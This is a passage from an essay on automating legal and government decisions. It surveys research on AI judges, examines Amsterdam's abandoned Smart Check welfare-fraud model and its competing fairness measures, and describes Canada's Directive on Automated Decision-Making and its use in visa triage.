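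Ordinary disputes also depend on what a reasonable person would have done, which no statute spells out. Christopher Buccafusco and colleagues compared chatbots' answers to such questions with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

### Would people think it fair?

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia described legal proceedings to members of the public and asked how fair they were. People thought the same proceedings were less fair with an AI judge than with a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or when people could understand its decision. The researchers think the two measures might close it.

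Whether an AI judge seems as fair as a human one depends on the human judge. A hearing and clear reasons make a judge seem fairer, whether human or AI. An AI judge that offers both could therefore seem as fair as a rushed magistrate who offers neither, but still less fair than a patient one.

The experiments also suggest that people preferred the human judge mainly because they expected her to decide more accurately and consider the case more thoroughly. Whether the judge would let people speak or understand their point of view mattered less. If that is right, much of the gap should disappear once people believe that models decide well. The participants also answered before most people had used a chatbot, so the gap could be quite different today.

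Some people may already prefer AI because they distrust the humans available. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a friend, an adult or a priest for guidance in 30 situations. The questions ranged from when the light bulb was invented to what to do about wanting revenge. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They favored AI for facts and people for social and moral questions, and those who had less trust in people were more likely to choose AI.

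Those were a small group of students asking for advice they could ignore, so it is hard to conclude much about courts from them. Still, a man who thinks the local judge hates his family would plausibly prefer a model. His preference would be evidence of a problem with the judge, which the court ought to investigate whether or not it uses a model.

Experience with AI might also change people's minds. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by the American Arbitration Association, which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. The association sells an AI product, and the survey doesn't show that experience creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. A well-publicised failure could also undo much of that trust, because Longoni and colleagues found that distrust spread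 from one algorithm to others.

### Being heard, and being judged by an equal

Suppose a model judges as accurately as the best human judge, and everyone knows it. Is there still a reason to keep the human?

One traditional answer is that people are entitled to be heard. Part of the value of a hearing is practical, because it lets a tenant explain that she paid the rent in cash to the landlord's brother. A machine could take that evidence perfectly well, but it may not be able to offer the attention of somebody who understands what eviction would mean for her. I suspect this argument will appeal to most people who have sat in front of an official deciding something important. But many human proceedings don't offer that attention either. Bail judges often decide before the hearing, and arbitrators in documents-only cases never meet the parties. So the argument supports proper hearings more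 strongly than it supports human judges.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be tried under the same law. She can think "that could have been me", and this makes her judgement a form of self-government, in which citizens judge one another as equals. A model can't be arrested or lose its children, so on this view the legal system won't be ready for AI judges until AI systems can also be defendants. This objection doesn't depend on how well a judge listens.

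Role reversibility explains, as accuracy can't, why it would seem wrong to replace a jury with twelve cleverer people from another country. But the roles are often reversible only in theory. A judge who owns three houses, for example, won't face eviction. Citizens could also vote for a machine that applies equally to all of them, including the legislators who approved it, and say that they were governing themselves through the vote. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a law is general but a verdict is about one person, so somebody has to take responsibility for applying the law to that person. That requirement seems right for a murder trial but excessive for a parking fine.

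### Judging the machine by its opinions

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks we should judge legal work by its quality, whether a person or a machine did it. He proposes that experts compare opinions written by a machine with opinions written by human judges. If the machine's are at least as persuasive, he thinks we should be willing to let it judge. He uses persuasiveness as the test because hard legal questions have no agreed answers to check against. When lawyers call a judge excellent, they mostly mean that her reasoning persuades them, and Volokh sees no reason to hold a machine to a different standard. He also suggests trying AI judges in arbitration.

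It is a fair test of legal writing, but an opinion can persuade by leaving things out. If it omits the email in which the owner approved the cheaper felt, someone who reads only the opinion won't notice. The experts would need the whole file and enough time to read it. As with AI marking, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Posner says much the same of human judges, whose opinions give an "official story" that can differ from their real motives. The objection therefore applies to both, unless we learn more about a judge by cross-examining her reasoning on appeal than we would about a model by doing the same.

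In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human judge. He considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, and finds that none of them supports it in every case. Humans are not always more accurate than machines. An automated system can let people submit evidence, and human decisions don't always come with reasons. American juries, for example, convict people without explaining why. Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

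He argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision. Someone whose tax refund depends on adding up four numbers loses nothing important if a machine adds them. But such a right can still make sense for a few decisions, and criminal conviction is the best candidate.

### When nobody can refuse

The roofer and the shop owner have good reason to risk using the AI Arbitrator. Suppose ordinary arbitration would cost them a total of $12,000 and the software cuts this by 35%, saving each of them $2,100. If the software led to two more wrong awards in every hundred, and half of those went against the roofer, he would face an extra 1% chance of losing $30,000, an expected loss of $300. He might sensibly accept that risk, and he would bear the loss himself.

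A criminal court that accepted the same trade-off would be accepting it on behalf of other people. Two more wrongful convictions in every hundred trials would mean 200 more in 10,000, and the savings would go to the taxpayer. Even if the court made no extra mistakes, the defendant would not have chosen it and could not take his case elsewhere. In convicting him, the community also blames him for what he did and may lock him up, which goes beyond settling who pays. The argument from role-reversibility is strongest here, because the people who blame him live under the same law and have to be prepared to say so.

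Compulsion alone doesn't rule out automation. A driver can't refuse a parking fine, but little is at stake if software issues a $60 fine and she can easily ask a person to take a fresh look at the case. The appeal needs to be quick, and the judge needs to start from the evidence rather than the software's decision.

Automation may also change what courts value. According to a review in Jotwell, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable" justice, in which a judge uses discretion in an individual case, from "codified" justice, which routinely applies standard procedures. They argue that law and technology develop together. If software handled most small cases, people might come to equate justice with uniform results and see a judge's mercy as a mistake.

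For now, AI models are more likely to assist judges than to replace them. Surveys suggest that most federal judges in the United States already use AI tools in some way. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in writing, although the answer didn't decide the case. Posner expects judges to rely on such tools increasingly without always admitting it. Unlike the roofer, who knows that software drafted his award and agreed to it, a litigant whose judge quietly consults a chatbot doesn't know about it and hasn't agreed to it. Courts could start by requiring judges to disclose such use.

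Offering defendants a choice wouldn't necessarily solve the problem in criminal courts. If a man in jail can have a machine trial tomorrow or a human one in four months, he may well take the machine because the state has made waiting so unpleasant. The roofer, by contrast, could refuse the software and keep working while a human arbitrator decided his case.

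## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, stopped after its trial

People who apply for welfare can't take their case to another office, so they have about as much say in how the state handles it as defendants do. In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a statistical model that selected welfare applications for city staff to investigate. The city had taken unusual care over the model, partly because the Dutch government had resigned two years earlier after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam still ended the project that November because it couldn't show that the model was fair.

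Most of what outsiders know comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed during the investigation. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center.

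The city wanted Smart Check to do the initial review in place of caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who get too much welfare have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's aim was to prevent those debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

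*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, describes what happened after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in the income department made the final decision. Staff could also investigate applications that the model hadn't flagged. Smart Check therefore supported decisions rather than making them, but a wrong flag could still lead to a stressful few weeks for someone who eventually got her full benefit.

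### The model and its safeguards

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates its score mostly by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised it. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

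Fatima, an invented applicant, left her husband last year and stayed with her sister and then a friend before she found a room, so she has four addresses on file. If that raises her score, the model can show that it did, which many systems can't. But none of the inputs the city has described would record why she moved.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The model could reproduce the investigators' prejudices, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. The training cases also differed from ordinary applicants. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such a sample will tend to give ordinary applicants risk scores that are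 too high.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. Staff carried out impact assessments, trained colleagues to resist automation bias and registered the algorithm publicly. They also tested the existing caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model.

### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

To test for bias, the city had to decide what an equal result would look like. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show why this was hard:

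| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth makes it look biased against Dutch ones.

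The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that groups should bear it equally. It rejected the fourth measure because it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

The second and third measures usually can't both be equal across groups, even though they seem nearly the same. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share that is blameless multiplied by the chance that a blameless person is flagged. For Dutch applicants that is 53.0% × 25.9% = 13.7%, and for the others 40.3% × 43.9% = 17.7%. When one group has a larger share of blameless people, equalising one measure leaves the other unequal, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

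Suppose 10 of 100 applicants from the north of a city have made a serious error, compared with 20 of 100 from the south. The model wrongly flags twice as many southerners as northerners, so the city raises the threshold for flagging southerners.

| | North | South, before | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rightly | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Flagged wrongly | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 5% | 10% | 5% |
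| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 50% | 50% | 38% |

The model is now fair by Amsterdam's measure, but half of the flagged northerners have done nothing wrong, compared with 38% of the flagged southerners. A northerner can therefore complain that the city flags him on weaker grounds. A blameless southerner can also complain, because her chance of being flagged is 5 in 80, slightly higher than a blameless northerner's 5 in 90. The model also now misses two more southerners who have made errors, and they may end up with debts.

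Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is a little too strong, since a more accurate model could reduce several disparities at once. But tuning can't make an imperfect model equal by every measure if the groups really differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post on the case, *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), attributes much of the confusion to a false intuition that every disparity could be zero.

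### What the tests found

The first serious test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they didn't have Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

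The caseworkers had the opposite bias from the model's and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Prejudice inherited from past cases therefore doesn't easily explain the model's bias.

The team then reweighted the training data. For people with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to past cases in which the person had made a serious error and more weight to those in which the person had done nothing wrong. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. When the team retrained the model on the reweighted data, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the new model also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

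The city hadn't tried to correct the other gaps. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse. The city didn't know this because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighborhoods, and that the city would struggle to detect it.

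| Who selected the applications | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men (the nationality gap had mostly gone) |
| Reweighted model, in live use | Women, Dutch nationals, parents |

### The live trial

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, so the nationality bias had returned in the opposite direction.

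The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the city had built it to flag fewer, and investigations were hardly more likely to find anything. It probably flagged more people because so many cases in its training data were suspect. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed that by raising the flagging threshold above 0.56, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

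Some of the gap between men and women may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed about 6,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

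The city's account of the results is more favorable to the model. Its project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam says that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they published the totals behind it, but their articles disagree about how the trial worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, who may have been different. Either way, nobody has good evidence that Smart Check performed better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

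### The objection to scoring people for suspicion

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members distrusted the idea from the start. The city took some of their advice and removed age and other inputs that might have led to discrimination, but in March 2022 the council told the city to stop altogether. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's personal data in this way was "disproportionate".

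De Zwart also thought no technical correction would be enough. He questioned whether a government may use data on people's past behavior to judge what they will do next. Fatima could make the same objection even if the model passed every fairness test. She hasn't submitted anything suspicious, but the model flags her because she resembles people who made errors. A caseworker who asks about a missing payslip is at least responding to something in her application.

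But the caseworker may also become suspicious of the four addresses without writing that down. The objection applies to profiling by people as well as by software, and a welfare office has to choose its cases somehow. It could investigate everyone, and until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which was far more intrusive. Or it could choose at random, so that an investigation implied no suspicion.

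Random selection is fair but finds very little. If 50 of 1,000 applicants have made serious errors, 70 random investigations will find three or four of them and needlessly trouble about 66 people. Caseworkers who are right 40% of the time would find 28 errors with the same 70 investigations and needlessly trouble 42 people. The council could reply that investigations shouldn't be so unpleasant. If the city began by phoning Fatima to ask about her addresses, a wrongful flag would take up five minutes of her time.

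De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. If that kind of model made a mistake, someone might just get a pointless letter. Amsterdam has since moved a little in this direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, since July 2025 the city has used software to select which requests for tax relief qualify. The requests come from residents with low incomes and little savings, and an employee makes the final decision.

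An algorithm meant to help people can still raise concerns. The national benefits office uses one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. But government auditors warned in May 2025 that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes, and the office was still using the algorithm in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

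Officials are also likely to misjudge how benefit recipients feel about such systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster one by AI that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling people they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The choice was hypothetical, and Smart Check didn't decide who got benefits, but the results suggest that a poll of all Amsterdammers would have been a poor substitute for asking the council. The council had been wound up by 2024.

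### The reply that people are biased too

Several people who worked on Smart Check thought critics were comparing it with a perfect process that didn't exist. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, since their selections were biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said her group had always complained about that bias.

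Later reports about another Dutch agency support their point that existing enforcement can be unequal. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. This gap doesn't prove that staff treated identical cases differently, and the minister wants an investigation.

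Gelman would compare the good and bad results of such a model with those of the procedure it replaces, and would compensate people it wrongly selects. By that standard, the officials have a good reply to anyone who thinks human selection is fair, but a weak case for Smart Check. In live use, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been. It found errors at about the same rate as they did, while selecting more people for investigation.

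### What the city gained by stopping

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, said the city wanted to see whether the model worked, not to insist that it must. Amsterdam was in a good position to stop if the model failed, which institutions often promise to do and then don't. It had decided beforehand to assess both bias and performance, its own staff had built the model, and the caseworkers could still take the work back. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had the authority to stop the project and expected to be blamed if he continued. He later told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a model with an enormous bias.

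The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than three months of the savings it had projected, so the trial was a reasonable risk if the projection was at all realistic. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to the people the city was trying to reach. Smart Check had been in development for years, but she and her colleagues heard about it only in the month the trial was due to begin. They were able to debate ending it, and in April 2024 they agreed with Groot Wassink's decision.

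His team had wanted about 12 more months. At the same rate of applications, that would probably have been long enough to tell a real gap between men and women from chance, provided the team stopped changing the model. Each new version would have needed new results. The longer trial might also have put more applicants through needless investigations. The city could have avoided much of that harm by checking the model's choices on closed cases, as it had in the earlier test.

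The city also used an odd standard to stop the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended it because the city couldn't rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty", which no trial could have done. The caseworkers had already failed the same test but kept their role. A fairer trial would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups in advance, randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, and held both to that limit.

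In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again, and the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Amnesty International went much further in June 2026, when it called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and told public bodies to stop using it immediately (van Trigt, 2026).

Amsterdam has let outsiders learn more from its failure than most governments have. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working systems in welfare and employment are still scarce. Amsterdam has been less open about its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

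## Written tests for whether to automate, starting with Canada's

Amsterdam chose its own criteria for judging Smart Check, whereas Canada's federal departments must all use the same test. Before a department lets software make or help make a decision about someone's rights or benefits, it must complete a scored questionnaire, publish the result and follow the rules for whichever of four impact levels applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, imposed these duties in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019.

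The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes decision support, despite the directive's title. The directive exempts systems that run only in a test environment, but a live trial like Amsterdam's probably wouldn't be exempt, because it affected real applicants.

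### Adding up the risk

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk for a department to answer. Riskier answers score more points.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| The project | 10 | 22 |
| The system | 9 | 17 |
| The algorithm | 9 | 15 |
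| The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| The impact on people | 20 | 52 |
| The data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The score as a percentage of 169 gives the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done about the risks, such as whom it consulted and whether it keeps an audit trail. A department that gets at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. In one Government of Canada assessment, completed under an older version of the tool, this deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46.

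The deduction can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. A project with 95 risk points is at 56%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. Any project that starts with about 86 to 99 points can drop a level this way. Some of the precautions that earn the deduction make a wrong decision less likely or easier to correct. But a department also gets points for protecting privacy, which doesn't help an applicant whose circumstances the software has no field for.

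The weights are also debatable. A system could get the maximum for its impact on people and for the type of decision and still have only 60 points, or 36%, which is about 26 points short of Level III. Most systems that can do serious harm probably get those points from the other questions, since they tend to use sensitive personal data. But a simple program that applies a harsh rule to a few harmless-looking facts might not.

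Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to pick the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about precautions, where the lowest score means no credit, but hard to defend for questions about risk, where a system looks safer the less the department knows about it. A Canadian department that hadn't checked how its system performed for some group, as Amsterdam hadn't for parents, would get the lowest risk score on that question. The department does have to complete the assessment again before launch, which gives it a chance to find out.

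### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, give senior officials more responsibility and improve testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements below come from the government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in places.

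| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account of how the system works, published online | The same, plus individual reasons for any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Published expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it, but staff can override it | As Level I | A person must make it | A person must make it |
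| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must also tell people in plain language that a system will make or assist the decision. At the higher levels, the notice must direct them to the published explanation. When the department refuses someone, it must explain to that person the main factors behind the system's output and how officials used it.

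The 2023 directive already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but its rule on human involvement didn't mention overrides. That matters because Australia's health department could claim that the delegate makes the final home-care decision, even though she can't change the amount. Under the Canadian draft, somebody would have to be able to override the result even at Level I, so the home-care algorithm would fail at every level.

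### A visitor visa, step by step

Grace, an invented applicant in Nairobi, wants to visit Canada for her daughter's graduation. Her application goes to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* explains that the department began using statistical models on online visitor-visa applications from China and India in 2018. It updated them in January 2022 and added a third model for every other country. Grace's application would go through roughly these steps:

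1. The model sorts the application as routine or not. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), routine cases include some applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
2. If the application is routine, the system approves her eligibility, meaning that she meets the conditions for a visitor visa.
3. If it isn't routine, an officer assesses her eligibility. The system distributes these applications among officers by how complex they are.
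4. In either case, an officer checks whether she is admissible, which is broadly whether there is a criminal, security or health reason to keep her out, and makes the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists this tool under "automated decision making", but it is decision support because the officer can overturn the system's finding that Grace is eligible. Still, an officer with a long queue has little reason to recheck an applicant the system has already found eligible.

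IRCC published its impact assessment in January 2022, which placed the tool at Level II. That level calls for at least one expert review. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, had carried one out in 2018, the year before the directive took effect. IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that this review doesn't cover everything in the directive. The review also can't have covered the third model, which Grace's application would go through, because IRCC introduced that model more than three years later.

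IRCC kept an officer to make the final decision, even though it could have let software make it at Level II.

Whether Level II is right depends on what IRCC was rating. The draft directive describes Level II effects as moderate, short-term and probably reversible. If an officer refuses Grace a visa, she can apply again, but she may miss her daughter's graduation, and that can't be reversed. IRCC can reply that the system can't refuse her. That seems to be the best argument for the moderate rating, and it depends on a wrong approval being less serious than a wrong refusal.

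### Letting software say yes but not no

IRCC says none of its AI tools can make or recommend a refusal. The department has a good reason to treat approvals and refusals differently. If the system wrongly approves Grace's eligibility, she has nothing to complain about and an officer still checks her admissibility. If it wrongly refused her, she would bear all the harm, and she would need reasons, a way to challenge them and somebody able to reverse the decision. Approving the easy cases by machine avoids most of that work and gives officers more time for applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form.

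The same reasoning explains why the directive requires individual reasons for refusals but not for approvals, since few people ask why their request was granted.

This arrangement suits decisions like visitor visas, where a mistaken approval does little harm. By contrast, releasing a dangerous prisoner or licensing a bad surgeon can hurt other people. A mistaken approval can also hurt the person who gets it, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients found when they had to repay money they shouldn't have received. And when a budget is fixed, approving too much for one person leaves less for others, so an approve-only system for home care would make somebody else wait longer.

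Bias can remain even if the software never refuses anyone. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 800 from each are eligible. The software classifies 600 of the eligible applicants from the first country as routine, but only 300 from the second, perhaps because fewer applicants from there have been to Canada. Officers decide the rest. They refuse everyone who isn't eligible, but also 10% of the eligible people they see.

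| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 800 | 800 |
| Approved by the model | 600 | 300 |
| Eligible applicants left for officers | 200 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused by officers | 20 | 50 |

The officers treat applicants from both countries alike and the software refuses nobody, but eligible people from the second country are two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused, and they wait longer. If officers start to see the applications the model leaves them as suspicious, and wrongly refuse 15%, wrong refusals rise to 30 for the first country and 75 for the second.

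The disadvantage can also compound. Someone Canada wrongly refused five years ago doesn't have the approval that might have made her next application routine.

IRCC is aware that sorting could influence officers. In its assessment of a tool for work permits, which used rules written by staff and no AI, IRCC (2023) says it trains officers not to let the sorting affect their decisions. The user manual explains that the groups don't indicate how risky an applicant is. This training is worthwhile, but telling officers to ignore an applicant's group is a weak safeguard if they can still see it. IRCC could hide the group, or test the training by sending officers some applications that the model had classified as routine, without telling them which ones. If officers refused more of these than expected, either they or the model would be making mistakes, and IRCC could check the files to find out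 which.

Another department already uses similar random checks. Its model prioritises employment insurance cases so that officers can work on the most important first, and a Government of Canada assessment lists "randomized manual spot checks" among the model's safeguards.

IRCC has continued to build eligibility models. In November 2025 it published an assessment of one for students who want to extend their study permits, according to the Open Government Portal. The stakes are probably higher than for visitor visas, since a student who loses her permit might have to abandon a degree. That gives IRCC more reason to keep refusals with officers.

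### A test that nobody can fail

No score on the Canadian questionnaire stops a project. A system that scores 100% is at Level IV, and the department can still use it if ministers approve and it meets the other requirements. The assessment determines how carefully a department has to automate. It comes closest to the question of whether to automate in a section on reasons for automation, which the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out near the start. The department has to give its rationale and expected benefits there, but a weak rationale doesn't by itself stop the project.

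An assessment might still stop a project indirectly. A manager who learns that her idea is at Level IV may drop it rather than take it to ministers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second version. If they abandon a project in between, they have no final assessment to publish, so the public record mostly shows projects that went ahead. A study of published assessments can't count the projects the test discouraged, so it will tend to understate the test's effect.

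At least some departments complete the assessments. IRCC told Parliament in December 2023 that it had published seven (*Inquiry of Ministry*, 2023). But publishing an assessment doesn't prove that its answers are right. The department that wants the system also scores it, and the Secretariat asks for documents only "upon request".

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sought comments on changes meant to increase compliance and verify it. Under the draft that followed, a senior official would have to approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of departments' reports. These duties would be useful, but departments would still be attesting to their own compliance. An unannounced check of ten assessments a year, by people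 with access to the systems, would probably reveal more.

The Secretariat's staff call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the changes to the tool's questions and scoring.

The directive is also an internal government policy, so applicants may struggle to rely on it in court. *Fair process* (2025), a Canadian legal thesis, argues that automation in immigration has made it hard for judges to review whether decisions were fair, and recommends adding procedural protections to the immigration statute. Statutory protections would help someone like Grace, who needs to know how an officer used the system's output before she can argue that he used it badly.

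### Two tests that ask whether to build at all

Researchers have written tests that come before Canada's. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is about software that uses machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and bases a decision on the prediction. They make seven objections to it:

1. A good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision, because knowing that a defendant may miss court doesn't tell a judge whether jail or a text-message reminder would work better.
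2. The outcome in the data is often only a stand-in for what people care about, as an arrest is for a crime.
3. The people in the training data often differ from those the model will be used on.
4. Many events in people's lives can't be predicted accurately, with or without machine learning.
5. Adjusting the model can't fully remove differences in how well it works for different groups.
6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff and money, which reduces the savings that justified the automation.
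7. People change their behavior to get a better score, so the score becomes less informative.

Wang and her co-authors examined eight real systems, including the COMPAS risk score, and found that the objections applied to every one. They conclude that developers should have to show that their systems aren't harmful, and they turn the objections into questions that critics can ask developers.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right when the people affected can't refuse. But most of these objections also apply to human decisions. A bail judge also has to make a difficult prediction, based on experience with defendants who may be unlike the current one. Most of the judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than a simple points system. If a court rejected the points system for failing objection four, it would be left with judges who fail it by more. The objections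 work better as a comparison, where an institution asks of each one whether the current process has the same problem and how much better or worse the software would be.

The seven objections also don't cover software that makes no prediction, such as the nursery's cancellation program.

Amanda Coston and colleagues approach the problem through validity, a term social scientists use for whether a measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023) offers two groups of questions for a team to answer before it builds anything, one about whether the predictive task is legitimate and the other about whether the data are suitable for it.

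A team would find these questions awkward if its visa model had learned from officers' past decisions. Such a model predicts what an officer would have decided, but Canada wants to know whether the visitor will respect the conditions of her visa. If officers used to be too suspicious of young men, the model could predict their decisions very accurately and repeat their bias. The team couldn't easily fix this by training the model on whether visitors went home on time, because it would have no such data for the people Canada refused. Researchers studying bail decisions met the same selection problem. Using the model only to approve applications makes the problem less harmful but doesn't remove it.

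### What the tests cover and miss

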